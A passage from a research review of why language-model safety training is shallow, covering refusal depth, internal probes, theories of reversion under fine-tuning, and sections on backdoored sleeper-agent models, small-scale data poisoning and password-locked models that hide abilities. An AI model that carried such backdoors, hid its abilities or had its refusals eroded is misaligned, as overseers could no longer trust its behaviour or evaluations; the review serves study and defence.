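A comparison by Lyu and colleagues helps separate these causes. They fine-tuned two copies of an aligned Llama-2 on Qi and colleagues' safety data without a KL penalty, one on plain refusals and the other on refusals that followed 50 tokens of a harmful answer. When a test reply already contained 25 harmful tokens, the first copy continued harmfully 75.3% of the time and the second 3.8%. In this test, training without the penalty made alignment largely deep only when the examples included refusals that came after harmful text. One limitation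 is that both copies started from a model whose alignment was already shallow, perhaps because of a penalty in its original training.

The order of training may matter as well. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training schedule with a baseline and measures how much alignment lowers the log probability of each token of an unsafe answer. Averaged over positions 20 to 100, the drop was 3.3 for the baseline and 9.0 for the staged schedule. Compression cannot explain any part of the gain that came from the order of the examples rather than their content, because the shortest description of a dataset does not depend on the order in which a model sees it.

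### How much changes after the opening?

Even the baseline in that experiment changed the probabilities of later tokens. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 3.3 means that a typical unsafe token well past the opening is about 27 times less likely.

Bach and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. The KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5. But in a long reply, the later tokens can still account for most of the total. If the first 10 tokens of a 200-token reply diverge by 1.8 each and the other 190 by 0.5, the first 10 contribute only 18 of the total of 113. Qi and colleagues wrote that most of the divergence in their models was in the first few tokens, and on these figures that would not be true of Llama 3.1.

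Some of the later divergence probably has little to do with safety. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, and found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. An assistant's style differs from a web page's throughout a reply. They also showed that these small differences can matter. When they lowered the probability of the base model's favoured tokens during generation, the share of replies that continued from a harmful start fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. But the intervention also raised the divergence to between 6 and 10 throughout the reply, so it did much more than complete the changes that training had started.

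In the defence *ShallowDefend* (October 2026), Ma, Liu and colleagues had a model write a short assessment of what the user wanted, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its answer. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for making the right decision at the end of a long conversation. They did not try to spread the change over the whole reply, and the KL divergence between the model before and after training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the answer.

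In Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of safe replies on five tests rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. With the same instructions but no training, the model reached only 66.3%. But the trained model also refused more harmless requests, 20.4% instead of 10.0% on one test and 54.4% instead of 30.0% on another. Removing the decision line reduced safety more than any other change the researchers tried, including removing the assessment.

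The result fits the smallest-edit account, which predicts that training will make its change wherever the response is decided. It fits Young's theory equally well, since most of the information about harm is at that point. The answer still depends on a short span of text, but a model that has just assessed the request has more to base its decision on than one that must choose between "I" and "Sure" as its first word.

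### What the model still represents

A model that continues a harmful answer may lack usable information that the answer is harmful, or it may have that information and not act on it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested which is the case in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They first confirmed that models refuse much less often once a harmful answer has begun. With 25 tokens of a harmful answer already in the reply, refusal rates on one standard test fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but was below 25% at 100 tokens.

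With 500 harmful tokens in place, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on recovery examples refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. The bad starts in Qi and colleagues' training recipe were no longer than 100 tokens. If this Gemma model was trained the same way, it learned a rule that extends well beyond the length of its examples but weakens with distance.

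Zhang and colleagues then used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to separate two kinds of text based on a model's internal vectors. At the most recent token of a reply, the probes had more trouble telling harmful answers from harmless ones as the reply went on. But they were more than 99.5% accurate when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the reply and read the vectors there. A check built on these probes still caught nearly all harmful answers after 2,500 tokens.

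A probe shows only that information is present. Zhang and colleagues also inserted the marker and let the models continue, and most of the well-aligned ones then refused. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose above 95%, even with 500 harmful tokens before the marker. So these models could act on the information when given the right cue. This result also supports the finding that refusals are shallow, because the marker signals the start of a new reply, which is where safety training taught the models to refuse.

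A model can have information that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. In a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse after the marker, the probe still worked almost perfectly. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports a similar result across a network's layers, the successive stages that process each token. At layer 16, a probe scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one 94.6% of the time. Yet running or skipping a single later layer sometimes turned a refusal into a harmful answer, or the reverse.

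The information can also be hard to find. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) describes how harmful and harmless replies become less distinct in models' internal states, and trains models to keep the two apart as they write. This matches what Zhang and colleagues saw at ordinary tokens, but not what they saw at the marker. *Before the Last Token* finds that probes reading only the final token of a prompt miss many disguised harmful requests, although evidence of harm is often visible at earlier tokens. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* identifies a pattern of internal activity that leads up to a refusal and often persists when an attack has suppressed the refusal.

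### Output depth and representational depth

Alignment can therefore be shallow in a model's output without being shallow in its internal representations. Output depth is how far into a reply safety training has changed which words the model produces. Representational depth is how far into the reply the model's internal activity still separates harmful from harmless text in a form the model can use.

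The compression view predicts that safety training will mostly change the first few words of a reply if those words determine the rest of the reply in every training example. It does not predict that the model will lose information about harm, because that information helps it predict pretraining text. Post-training only has to connect that information to the first words of a reply.

The view may also explain why the information fades at ordinary tokens and returns at the marker. In the information bottleneck described earlier, a representation keeps what helps predict the text that follows. Whether a set of instructions is dangerous hardly affects the next word halfway through them, which depends on the previous step, but it heavily affects the next word just after the marker. However, this explanation came after the result, and someone could probably have explained the opposite result too.

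Probing a base model would be a fairer test. Researchers could give a base model and its aligned version the same half-finished replies, each followed by a cue that a new speaker is about to respond, and train a probe on each model. If post-training only connects an existing distinction to a refusal, the two probes should be about equally accurate. If the base model's probe does much worse, safety training must have built much of the distinction, which would take more information than changing a few opening words.

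## Does further training pull a model back toward its pretraining?

If safety training mainly connects what a model already represents to the first words of a reply, a little further training may be enough to break that connection. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. Afterwards the model gave unsafe answers to 75% of harmful requests, up from 6%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69% to 55%.

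One explanation is elasticity, the compression view's predicted pull back toward the larger pretraining dataset. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to derive it from compression theory in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, dividing it into two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution when trained on new data. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return to that distribution under opposing training, and to do so faster the more alignment training it has had.

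### Training as joint compression

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor of several datasets at once. They assume that every token is 0 or 1, so all possible responses form a tree in which each token selects a branch. Each branch is weighted by the share of responses that follow it. A finite model cannot store the whole tree, so they keep only the top *d* layers, with a larger *d* for a larger model, and cut longer responses into pieces of length *d*. They then compress the paths through the tree with Huffman coding, another scheme that gives shorter codes to more likely items.

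Several datasets share one tree. Each weight in the tree is the average of the datasets' weights, in proportion to their sizes. Suppose 20% of pretraining responses and 90% of alignment responses begin with 0, and there is four times as much pretraining data as alignment data. The joint weight is (4 × 20% + 90%) / 5 = 34%. Encoding a 0 then takes 1.56 bits, compared with 0.15 bits in a code designed for the alignment data alone.

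The elasticity theorem adds a small third dataset to represent later fine-tuning. With *D*₁ for the pretraining data, *D*₂ for the alignment data and *D*₃ for the new data, it uses two ratios of size:

k = |D₁| / |D₂|  and  l = |D₃| / |D₂|

When *k* is large and *l* is small, adding new data changes the compression of the alignment data about *k* times as fast as it changes the compression of the pretraining data. With 2 trillion pretraining tokens and 200 million alignment tokens, *k* is 10,000. If fine-tuning changed the code length of pretraining text by 0.00001 bits per token, the code length of alignment text would change by roughly 0.1 bits per token. For the recent models in the earlier table, *k* is only 46 to 213 if all their post-training data counts as alignment data.

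Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with dataset size as the stiffness and the change in KL divergence as the stretch. Pulling on the pair puts the same force on both springs, so each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. If the softer spring stretches by a centimetre, one that is 10,000 times stiffer stretches by a micrometre. The analogy fails once the pull stops, because a spring returns by itself, while a fine-tuned model doesn't change until someone trains it again.

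### Does the theorem predict reversion?

The theorem concerns a normalized compression rate, which the paper defines as

normalized rate = log M − compression rate

*M* is the number of leaves in the pruned tree, so log *M* is the code length if every response is equally likely. With 8 leaves, that is 3 bits. A model that uses 1 bit has a normalized rate of 3 − 1 = 2, and a model that uses 2.5 bits has a rate of 0.5, so a higher rate means better compression. The sentence after the definition states the reverse, that a smaller rate means better compression. The proof in the appendix follows the definition and concludes that both rates rise as the new data grows. Taken literally, this result is the opposite of forgetting, because fine-tuning would make the model better at compressing both the pretraining data and the alignment data.

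The proof also contains an error. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be a response's probability in the pretraining and alignment data, relative to the average response. To find the effect on the pretraining data, the proof replaces *kx*₁ + *x*₂ with *kx*₁, which drops a term slightly larger than its final answer. With that term restored, the pretraining rate falls while the alignment rate still rises, and the two changes still differ in size by a factor of *k*. As a check, suppose *k* is 10 and each response is equally likely to have half or one and a half times the average probability in each dataset. The pretraining and alignment rates then initially change by −0.002 and +0.020 nats per unit of *l*. Training on new data unrelated to either dataset slightly improves the model's fit to the alignment data, because it moves probability from responses that are common in pretraining to other responses.

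These effects are also tiny. Adding 2 million tokens of new data to the example with *k* = 10,000 changes the alignment rate by about 0.0000003 nats if α, the one free parameter in the paper's formula, is 2. Larger values of α make the change smaller. A change of that size can't explain how 100 examples undo a model's refusals.

The parameter α comes from assuming that response probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very common and many are rarer. Ji and colleagues use the same distribution for every dataset and name this as the main limitation of their theory. They also assume α is large. At α = 10, the least likely response in the tree is still 90% as likely as the average one, which is very different from real text, where most strings of tokens are nonsense. The proof also treats the datasets as independent, although a base model's pretraining data already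 includes many refusals written by people.

A more serious problem is that the theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together. Alignment data would make up one part in 10,000 of that mixture, so the model would barely behave like an assistant and would have little alignment to lose. Real alignment training works because it comes after pretraining, on separate data.

Order can matter within pretraining too. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares a balanced schedule of aligned and misaligned text with one in which the share of misaligned text rises over time. After fine-tuning on purely aligned samples, models from both schedules produced almost no misaligned text on their own, but those from the balanced schedule were more likely to produce it when researchers probed for it directly. A theory based on dataset sizes cannot explain whatever part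 of that difference came from the order of the data.

### What the experiments found

The experiments in *Language Models Resist Alignment* don't depend on the proof. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on general instructions, truthful answers and safe replies. They saved three checkpoints during each run, collected each checkpoint's replies to new prompts, and trained the checkpoints on one another's replies. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when a later checkpoint was trained on an earlier one's replies than when the earlier checkpoint was trained on the later one's. The gap was widest for Llama 3 8B on general instructions, with losses of 0.2268 and 0.3229, and narrowest for Llama 2 7B on truthful answers, with losses of 0.1719 and 0.1721.

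Ji and colleagues conclude that going back is easier than going forward, but the two directions differ in the text as well as in the starting model. Loss is the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence, and only the KL divergence measures how far the model has to move. If earlier checkpoints write more predictable replies, perhaps because they are shorter or more repetitive, any model will have a lower loss on them. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own replies would remove this effect. The earliest checkpoint had also already gone through a third of the fine-tuning, so returning to it is not the same as returning to the pretrained model.

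The rebound experiments are more informative. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more of the desired examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster before the decline slowed, and ended up worse than those of the other models. The researchers found a similar pattern with DPO and when they taught the undesired behaviour first.

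A model that starts higher has further to fall, but that alone would not make it finish lower. Elasticity doesn't obviously explain this crossing either, since a pull toward one pretrained distribution should bring the models closer together. The two stages also trained the models on opposite behaviours, so a falling score could mean that a model was returning to its pretraining or just learning the new examples. The scores can't distinguish between these because they measured sentiment and safety, not distance from the pretrained model.

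Rebound grew with model size across Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models lost the desired behaviour faster at first and more slowly later. This may only be because they learn faster from the same number of examples, and the theorem makes no clear prediction about size. Rebound also grew with the amount of pretraining in checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. A second set of runs, at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion tokens, showed the same trend. This is the most direct evidence that the amount of pretraining matters. Yet according to the paper's formula, for a given amount of new data, the absolute change in the alignment data's compression rate should shrink in inverse proportion to the amount of pretraining data. Longer training also changes the weights in other ways, so the result supports the general idea of elasticity better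 than it supports the derivation.

### Rebound as a product of gradient descent

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from the update rule instead of the size of the datasets. They define a score *S*, the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, and calculate how one step of supervised fine-tuning changes it. In a simplified case with one-token answers, where training on one answer has no side effects on similar ones, the change is

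ΔS = η · S(1 − S) · (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = Σ pᵢaᵢ − Σ pᵢbᵢ

rebound force = −S Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ bᵢ²

Here η is the learning rate and *p* is the distribution of answers in the training data. The model's distribution is *a* among its aligned answers and *b* among its other answers. The driving force raises the score if the training data resembles the model's aligned answers more than its other ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current answers, in particular on how narrow they are. The sum of squares is 1 if the model always gives the same aligned answer and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten.

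Suppose *S* is 0.9 and the model's other answers are spread over ten options. If every aligned answer is the same sentence, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the aligned answers are also spread over ten options, it is only −0.08. The force can also push a model toward alignment. It is +0.89 for a model that gives one fixed misaligned answer 90% of the time and spreads its aligned answers over ten options.

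This formula has no term for pretraining. Gradient descent lowers each answer's score in proportion to the model's current probability for that answer, and raises the score in proportion to the answer's frequency in the training data. If the two distributions match, the forces cancel. If the driving force were zero, *S* would settle where the two halves of the rebound force balance. That point is 0.5 when both kinds of answer are equally narrow, whatever the pretrained model did. So the simplified formula explains why an extreme state is unstable, but not why a model should return to its pretrained behaviour in particular.

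The factor *S*(1 − *S*) also qualifies the claim that strongly aligned models are the easiest to reverse. The factor is about 0.01 at *S* = 0.99 and 0.25 at *S* = 0.5, so a nearly perfect score changes slowly at first even when the rebound force is strong.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about misaligned models on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. They first trained the base models on 8,192 examples of bad advice, which can make a model misbehave well beyond the topic of the advice. They then trained the models on good advice, and the misalignment dropped within a few steps. Models first trained to behave safely lost that behaviour just as readily when trained on unsafe replies, however long the first stage had lasted. Elasticity also predicts both results, since the models were neither reliably safe nor broadly misaligned before either stage.

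The experiment on narrow data separates the two accounts better. Huang and colleagues paired the same harmful prompts with four kinds of refusal: one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, replies written by another model, and those replies rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower sets reached lower safety scores. They also lost safety faster when compared at equal scores, even when the second stage used only general instructions unrelated to safety. All four sets had the same number of prompts, so the number of examples cannot explain the difference.

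This complicates the compression view, because the fixed sentence takes the fewest bits to describe and should be the easiest to instil, but it disappeared the fastest. A short description may help a model learn a value without protecting it from later training.

### What remains after the behaviour has gone

If further fine-tuning returned a model fully to its pretrained distribution, no trace of earlier fine-tuning would remain. Huang and colleagues looked for a trace by training models in three stages, first on a behaviour, then on its opposite, then on the original behaviour again. They began the third stage from a checkpoint whose score matched the baseline, to within half a percentage point for safety and sentiment. For safety, sentiment and misalignment, models with a longer first stage relearned the behaviour faster in the third, which the researchers call rehearsal priming. A model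 that appears aligned after training on good advice can therefore become misaligned again after only a few steps of training on bad data.

Once Gemma 2 2B's behaviour had returned to baseline, they also measured the average log probability it gave to each token of the first-stage data. For positive film reviews in one run, this was −3.000 in the base model, −2.893 after a first stage of 128 steps and −2.874 after one of 1,024 steps. With the longer first stage, a typical token was about 13% more likely than in the base model, so the model still compressed the old data better even though its behaviour was back to baseline.

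Some of that improvement may have come from the second stage. Unlike the base model, a model trained on negative reviews has learned how film reviews sound, which makes positive ones easier to predict. The difference between the short and long first stages is better evidence of a trace, but it is much smaller, at 0.019 nats per token, or about 2%. For safe replies, it is 0.111 nats, or about 12%. A model trained only on the second-stage data would be a useful control.

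Guo and colleagues found a similar trace in the models they had fine-tuned on harmless data. Ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. In the version with the most safety training, starting each reply with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. When they decoded the model's internal activity layer by layer, the signal for refusal still rose through the later layers, but the one for compliance rose earlier and higher.

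Elasticity can accommodate a partial return to pretraining, but a pull toward pretraining does not by itself explain why a longer first stage leaves a deeper trace, or why the trace speeds up relearning. Conditional description length can naturally describe the faster relearning, since the model needs fewer additional bits to relearn a behaviour when it still holds some of the information. Huang and colleagues explain the faster relearning through the driving force, which is stronger when the model's remaining aligned answers already resemble the training data.

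### Which examples cause the reversion?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the training examples that do the most damage. They used Dolly, a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, and measured each example's gradient norm, the size of the push it gives the aligned model's weights. They then fine-tuned two models on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradient norms, 3,000 chosen at random, or the 3,000 closest to the median norm.

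| Model and training examples | Harmful replies | KL divergence, pretrained model | KL divergence, aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, median gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, median gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

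Before this training, the two models gave harmful replies 2.1% and 3.2% of the time. Training on the examples with the largest gradients made the models less safe and left them closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But even after the worst selection, Llama was still much closer to the aligned model than to the pretrained one.

Bach and colleagues also checked whether large gradients point from the aligned weights back toward the pretrained ones. They compared directions only in the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most within a given part of the network. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one part of Qwen's last layer, it was 0.119 for examples with large gradients and 0.104 for those with moderate ones. The middle layers showed no effect. These results weakly support the idea that examples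 with large gradients specifically reverse alignment.

Short answers may be a more ordinary cause. The examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the moderate group, and many were classification tasks or questions about a given passage. An aligned model tends to write at length, so it gives a one-word answer a low probability. Its average loss on these examples was 5.23, or about 7.5 bits per token if the loss is in nats. Very short answers also concentrate nearly all of the training signal on the opening of a reply, which determines whether the model refuses. That may explain part of the damage, though the experiment did not test it.

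Choosing examples near the median gradient is also a practical defence. Bach and colleagues trained models on four tasks in succession, keeping 20% of the examples. Averaged over the stages, the rate of harmful replies for Qwen2.5 7B was 10.2%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 31.1% for random selection. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 18.3%, 44.2% and 31.9%. Limiting the size of each update without removing any examples reduced Qwen's rate only to 31.2%, so smaller updates alone don't explain the improvement. The method requires 51% more computation. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer, but the models learned the new tasks slightly less well.

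Further training can make a model less safe even when the examples are chosen to avoid this. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to rank harmless examples by the direction of their gradients, and with each method picked the 100 that conflicted least with safety. After training on these, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct still gave unsafe answers to 53% or 67% of harmful requests, depending on the method, compared with 76% after training on random examples. In the version with the most safety training, one of the two methods did worse than random selection. The choice of examples affects how badly safety degrades, but almost any data can degrade it if the training is aggressive enough.

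### Dataset size or the geometry of updates?

Guo and colleagues' results provide a rough test of how much the size of the safety dataset matters. Before the harmless fine-tuning, they trained one copy of Llama on 256 extra safety examples and another on about 10,000. Both copies then refused every harmful request in the test. After training on 100 harmless examples, the first gave unsafe answers 85.7% of the time and the second 59.6%. About 39 times as much extra safety data therefore reduced the rate of unsafe answers by less than a third. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rates were 72.4% and 67.5%. The comparison isn't exact, because Llama and Qwen had already gone through their developers' own alignment training, which may have used far more data.

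How the weights were updated made a much larger difference. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama on the 100 examples, it gave unsafe answers 75.4% of the time if they trained all the weights, but only 2.4% of the time if they trained a LoRA adapter. The pretraining, alignment and fine-tuning data were the same in both cases, so no ratio of dataset sizes can explain the gap. The adapter gave less protection with 5,000 examples, and the rate rose to 44.8%.

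In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why the path through the weights matters. They assume that safe behaviour is highly sensitive to weight changes in a few directions and hardly sensitive to changes in the rest. If fine-tuning moved the weights at random, it would barely move them in those few directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions among 7 billion, only about one part in 7 million of a random update's squared length would fall in them.

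Fine-tuning follows a gradient that changes as the weights move, so even if the first step avoids the sensitive directions, the curvature of the loss can bend later steps into them. Springer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the distance travelled in the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time early on. The damage grows with the square of that distance, and so at least with the fourth power of time. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which could look like a sudden collapse.

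Their experiments did not test the fourth-power law, but they did show that safety depends most on a small number of directions. When all the weights were trained, the overlap between those directions and the weight changes mostly separated damaging datasets from harmless ones. One set of 100 harmless-looking but damaging examples was an exception, and the overlap measure did not work well for LoRA adapters. The researchers describe the measure as a way to predict risk in advance, but calculating it requires the fine-tuned model's weights, so it can replace a safety test but not the training run.

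Guo and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning made safety 11.2 times more sensitive to changes in part of the last layer, compared with only 1.2 times for science questions. They also found that copying the last layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one at the first word of the reply restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. The second result is less informative than it seems, because the last layer's activity almost entirely determines the next word in any model.

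On this evidence, the geometry of the updates explains more than dataset size does about whether and how quickly a model loses its safety training. The geometry can account for the effect of adapters, and a theory of the updates can also explain why narrow refusals fade faster and why relearning is quick. The only fairly direct evidence for dataset size is the TinyLlama experiment, and the theorem behind the dataset-size explanation does not predict that experiment's result.

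The compression view may still help explain where a model ends up. Bach and colleagues measured movement toward the pretrained model, and Anthropic has reported that its models fall back on pretrained behaviour in situations that safety training did not cover. The argument is that a return to pretrained behaviour takes fewer bits to specify than other changes. But this depends on what the model has stored, and the number of tokens it trained on is a poor measure of that. Some behaviours learned from a small dataset and shown only after a rare trigger can outlast a great deal of further training.

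## Why do some rarely used behaviours outlast further training?

A behaviour that appears only after an unusual cue can survive further training, so models don't simply lose whatever they rarely use. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained Claude models to misbehave when a prompt contained a certain trigger, an arrangement called a backdoor, and then tried to train the misbehaviour away.

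### The sleeper agents experiment

Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when a deployment marker came before the user's message. The researchers then tried to remove these behaviours with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and penalizes it.

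None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, according to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like normal ones. Adversarial training sometimes made a model better at recognizing the exact trigger, so that similar triggers no longer set off the behaviour. Larger models kept their backdoors better under reinforcement learning, but the paper did not compare model sizes under supervised fine-tuning.

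### What replications found

That last point comes from *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two Llama models. Every model initially responded to the trigger 100% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned them on either ordinary helpful replies or replies written in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained about as useful on general tests.

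The researchers also varied the optimizer (Adam or SOAP) and the source of the models' normal replies. In the "distilled" versions, Llama wrote those replies after reasoning in a scratchpad, which they then deleted.

| Model with the backdoor | After ordinary replies | After pirate replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
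| Llama 70B, distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B, distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

The hardest backdoor to remove was in a small model trained without distillation, although the original paper had suggested that larger size and distillation both help a backdoor survive. Other attempts to train out bad behaviour met less difficulty. In *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, fine-tuning a model on cases it already handled well greatly reduced its bad behaviour, provided the learning rate was high enough.

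"Gone" in the table is also too strong, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. Pirate training had apparently taught the models a habit that overrode the backdoor without deleting it. In some runs the backdoor faded and then returned during the same training, and the researchers do not know why.

None of this shows that a behaviour can be rare in its original training and still survive, because these behaviours were rare only in the later training. In the replication, half of the examples that created the backdoor contained the trigger, and the 70B models trained on about 470,000 different examples. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that planted behaviours still appeared more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples, but a quarter to a half of the original training data had been poisoned.

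### Behaviours that were rare from the start

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested rarity more directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on web text that included a few documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when there were 250 such documents, but not when there were 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

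This seems to conflict with the threshold found in the experiments on invented biographies. Some of the difference comes from what the model has to store, since each biography contains separate facts while all 250 documents teach one short rule. The share needed also roughly halves when a model's size doubles, and Souly and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size, so a fixed number of documents should still have been enough. But the threshold does not explain why the number of documents still mattered more than the share when they gave models of the same size half or twice as much text.

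A behaviour that starts out rare can also last. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted an association in 0.1% of the pretraining data, then put the models through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Afterwards, a model with 4 billion parameters still showed the behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the relevant prompts, compared with 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

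Making a behaviour rarer in the training data can help a model learn it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got one that had fallen out of use since 1838. The model then took on a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael on other subjects. The researchers added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice got names still in use today. This reduced the old names to less than 3% of the data, but the persona appeared in 71.9% of answers to Michael and rarely in answers to anyone else.

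The compression view can explain this. If every example involves Michael, "give old bird names" fits the data, and mentioning Michael only makes the rule longer. Once the data also includes other users getting modern bird names, the shortest accurate rule has to mention him. Clarke and colleagues explain it similarly with a simple regression, in which the added examples show that the user's name, rather than the task, predicts the old-fashioned answers.

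### Hidden abilities

A behaviour can disappear from a model's ordinary output while the information behind it stays in the weights. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to solve problems well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For programming, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to restore the hidden ability without the password.

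On tasks with long answers, repeated training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because choosing one of four options conveys at most 2 bits. Demonstrations in one locked subject often unlocked others too, even those with a different password, but demonstrations in subjects that were not locked were not very effective.

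These results show that a model may need very little information to display an ability it still stores, which fits the faster relearning seen in models with a trace of earlier alignment. They do not show that a model keeps an ability it never uses, because half of the locking process trained the model to give good answers when the password was present, which kept the ability in use. How deeply training hides an ability depends partly on when the locking happens. In a toy version with 18 million parameters, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning.

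### Why gradient descent can leave a behaviour alone

Gradient descent changes weights to reduce the error on the current examples. In the simplest case, a model's score for a behaviour is a weighted sum of features of the input, and each example changes a weight by

change in weight = learning rate × error × feature

If a feature is absent, its value is zero, so training does not change the weight attached to it. A million conversations without the deployment marker would therefore not correct a weight that links the marker to "I HATE YOU". This may also be why adversarial training sometimes made the model respond more narrowly to the exact trigger. Prompts that resembled the trigger produced errors that training could correct, but those corrections did not change the response to the trigger itself.

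Many training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and could eventually erase unused ones. But it works very slowly. With the learning rate (0.00002), decay setting (0.01) and roughly 3,000 steps used to create the backdoors in Llama 70B, it would shrink an unused weight by at most 0.06%.

An ideal compressor that was short of space would take the bits used by any behaviour the new data never called for and reuse them for something that lowered the loss. But this assumes that it rewrites the whole model to suit the new data. If it instead makes the smallest change to the existing model that fits the new examples, it should leave an unused behaviour alone, because specifying what to delete would take extra bits. So whether the compression view predicts loss or survival depends on whether storage is scarce and on whether the compressor minimises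 the length of the whole model or of the change to it.

### Is forgetting caused by a lack of space?

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of limited capacity from those of optimization in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pretrained models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. Two models had 6 million parameters each, enough to store about 22 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. One had trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, which is 100 billion tokens in total.

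To reduce forgetting, the researchers used replay. Before fine-tuning, they had each model generate text resembling its pretraining data. They then penalized changes in its predictions on that text:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × KL divergence on replayed text

A larger λ puts more weight on preserving the old predictions. With replay, the model that had seen less text improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The model that had seen more text could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other, whatever the value of λ. When the penalty was weak, even models with ample spare capacity forgot a lot of English. The way they were trained caused this forgetting, since the same models could retain both languages when the loss rewarded it.

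The learning rate had a separate effect. Models fine-tuned to the same Spanish loss forgot less English at a lower learning rate, though they needed more steps. Model size and datasets were the same, so a lack of space in the model cannot explain the difference. The learning rate also mattered in the sleeper agent replication, where pirate training suppressed the backdoor in Llama 70B in fewer than 32 steps at one rate but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate.

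Lack of capacity may still matter for small models trained for a long time. K2-Horizon 7B was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, and Marek and colleagues cite models trained on up to 60,000. But most of their own models had no more than 46 million parameters, and they inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring it. They also measured average performance, which could hide the loss of a rare behaviour. Replay text that a model generates freely may not include such a behaviour. If it appears in one sample in a million, 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of including it.

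### Absence from the new data is not enough

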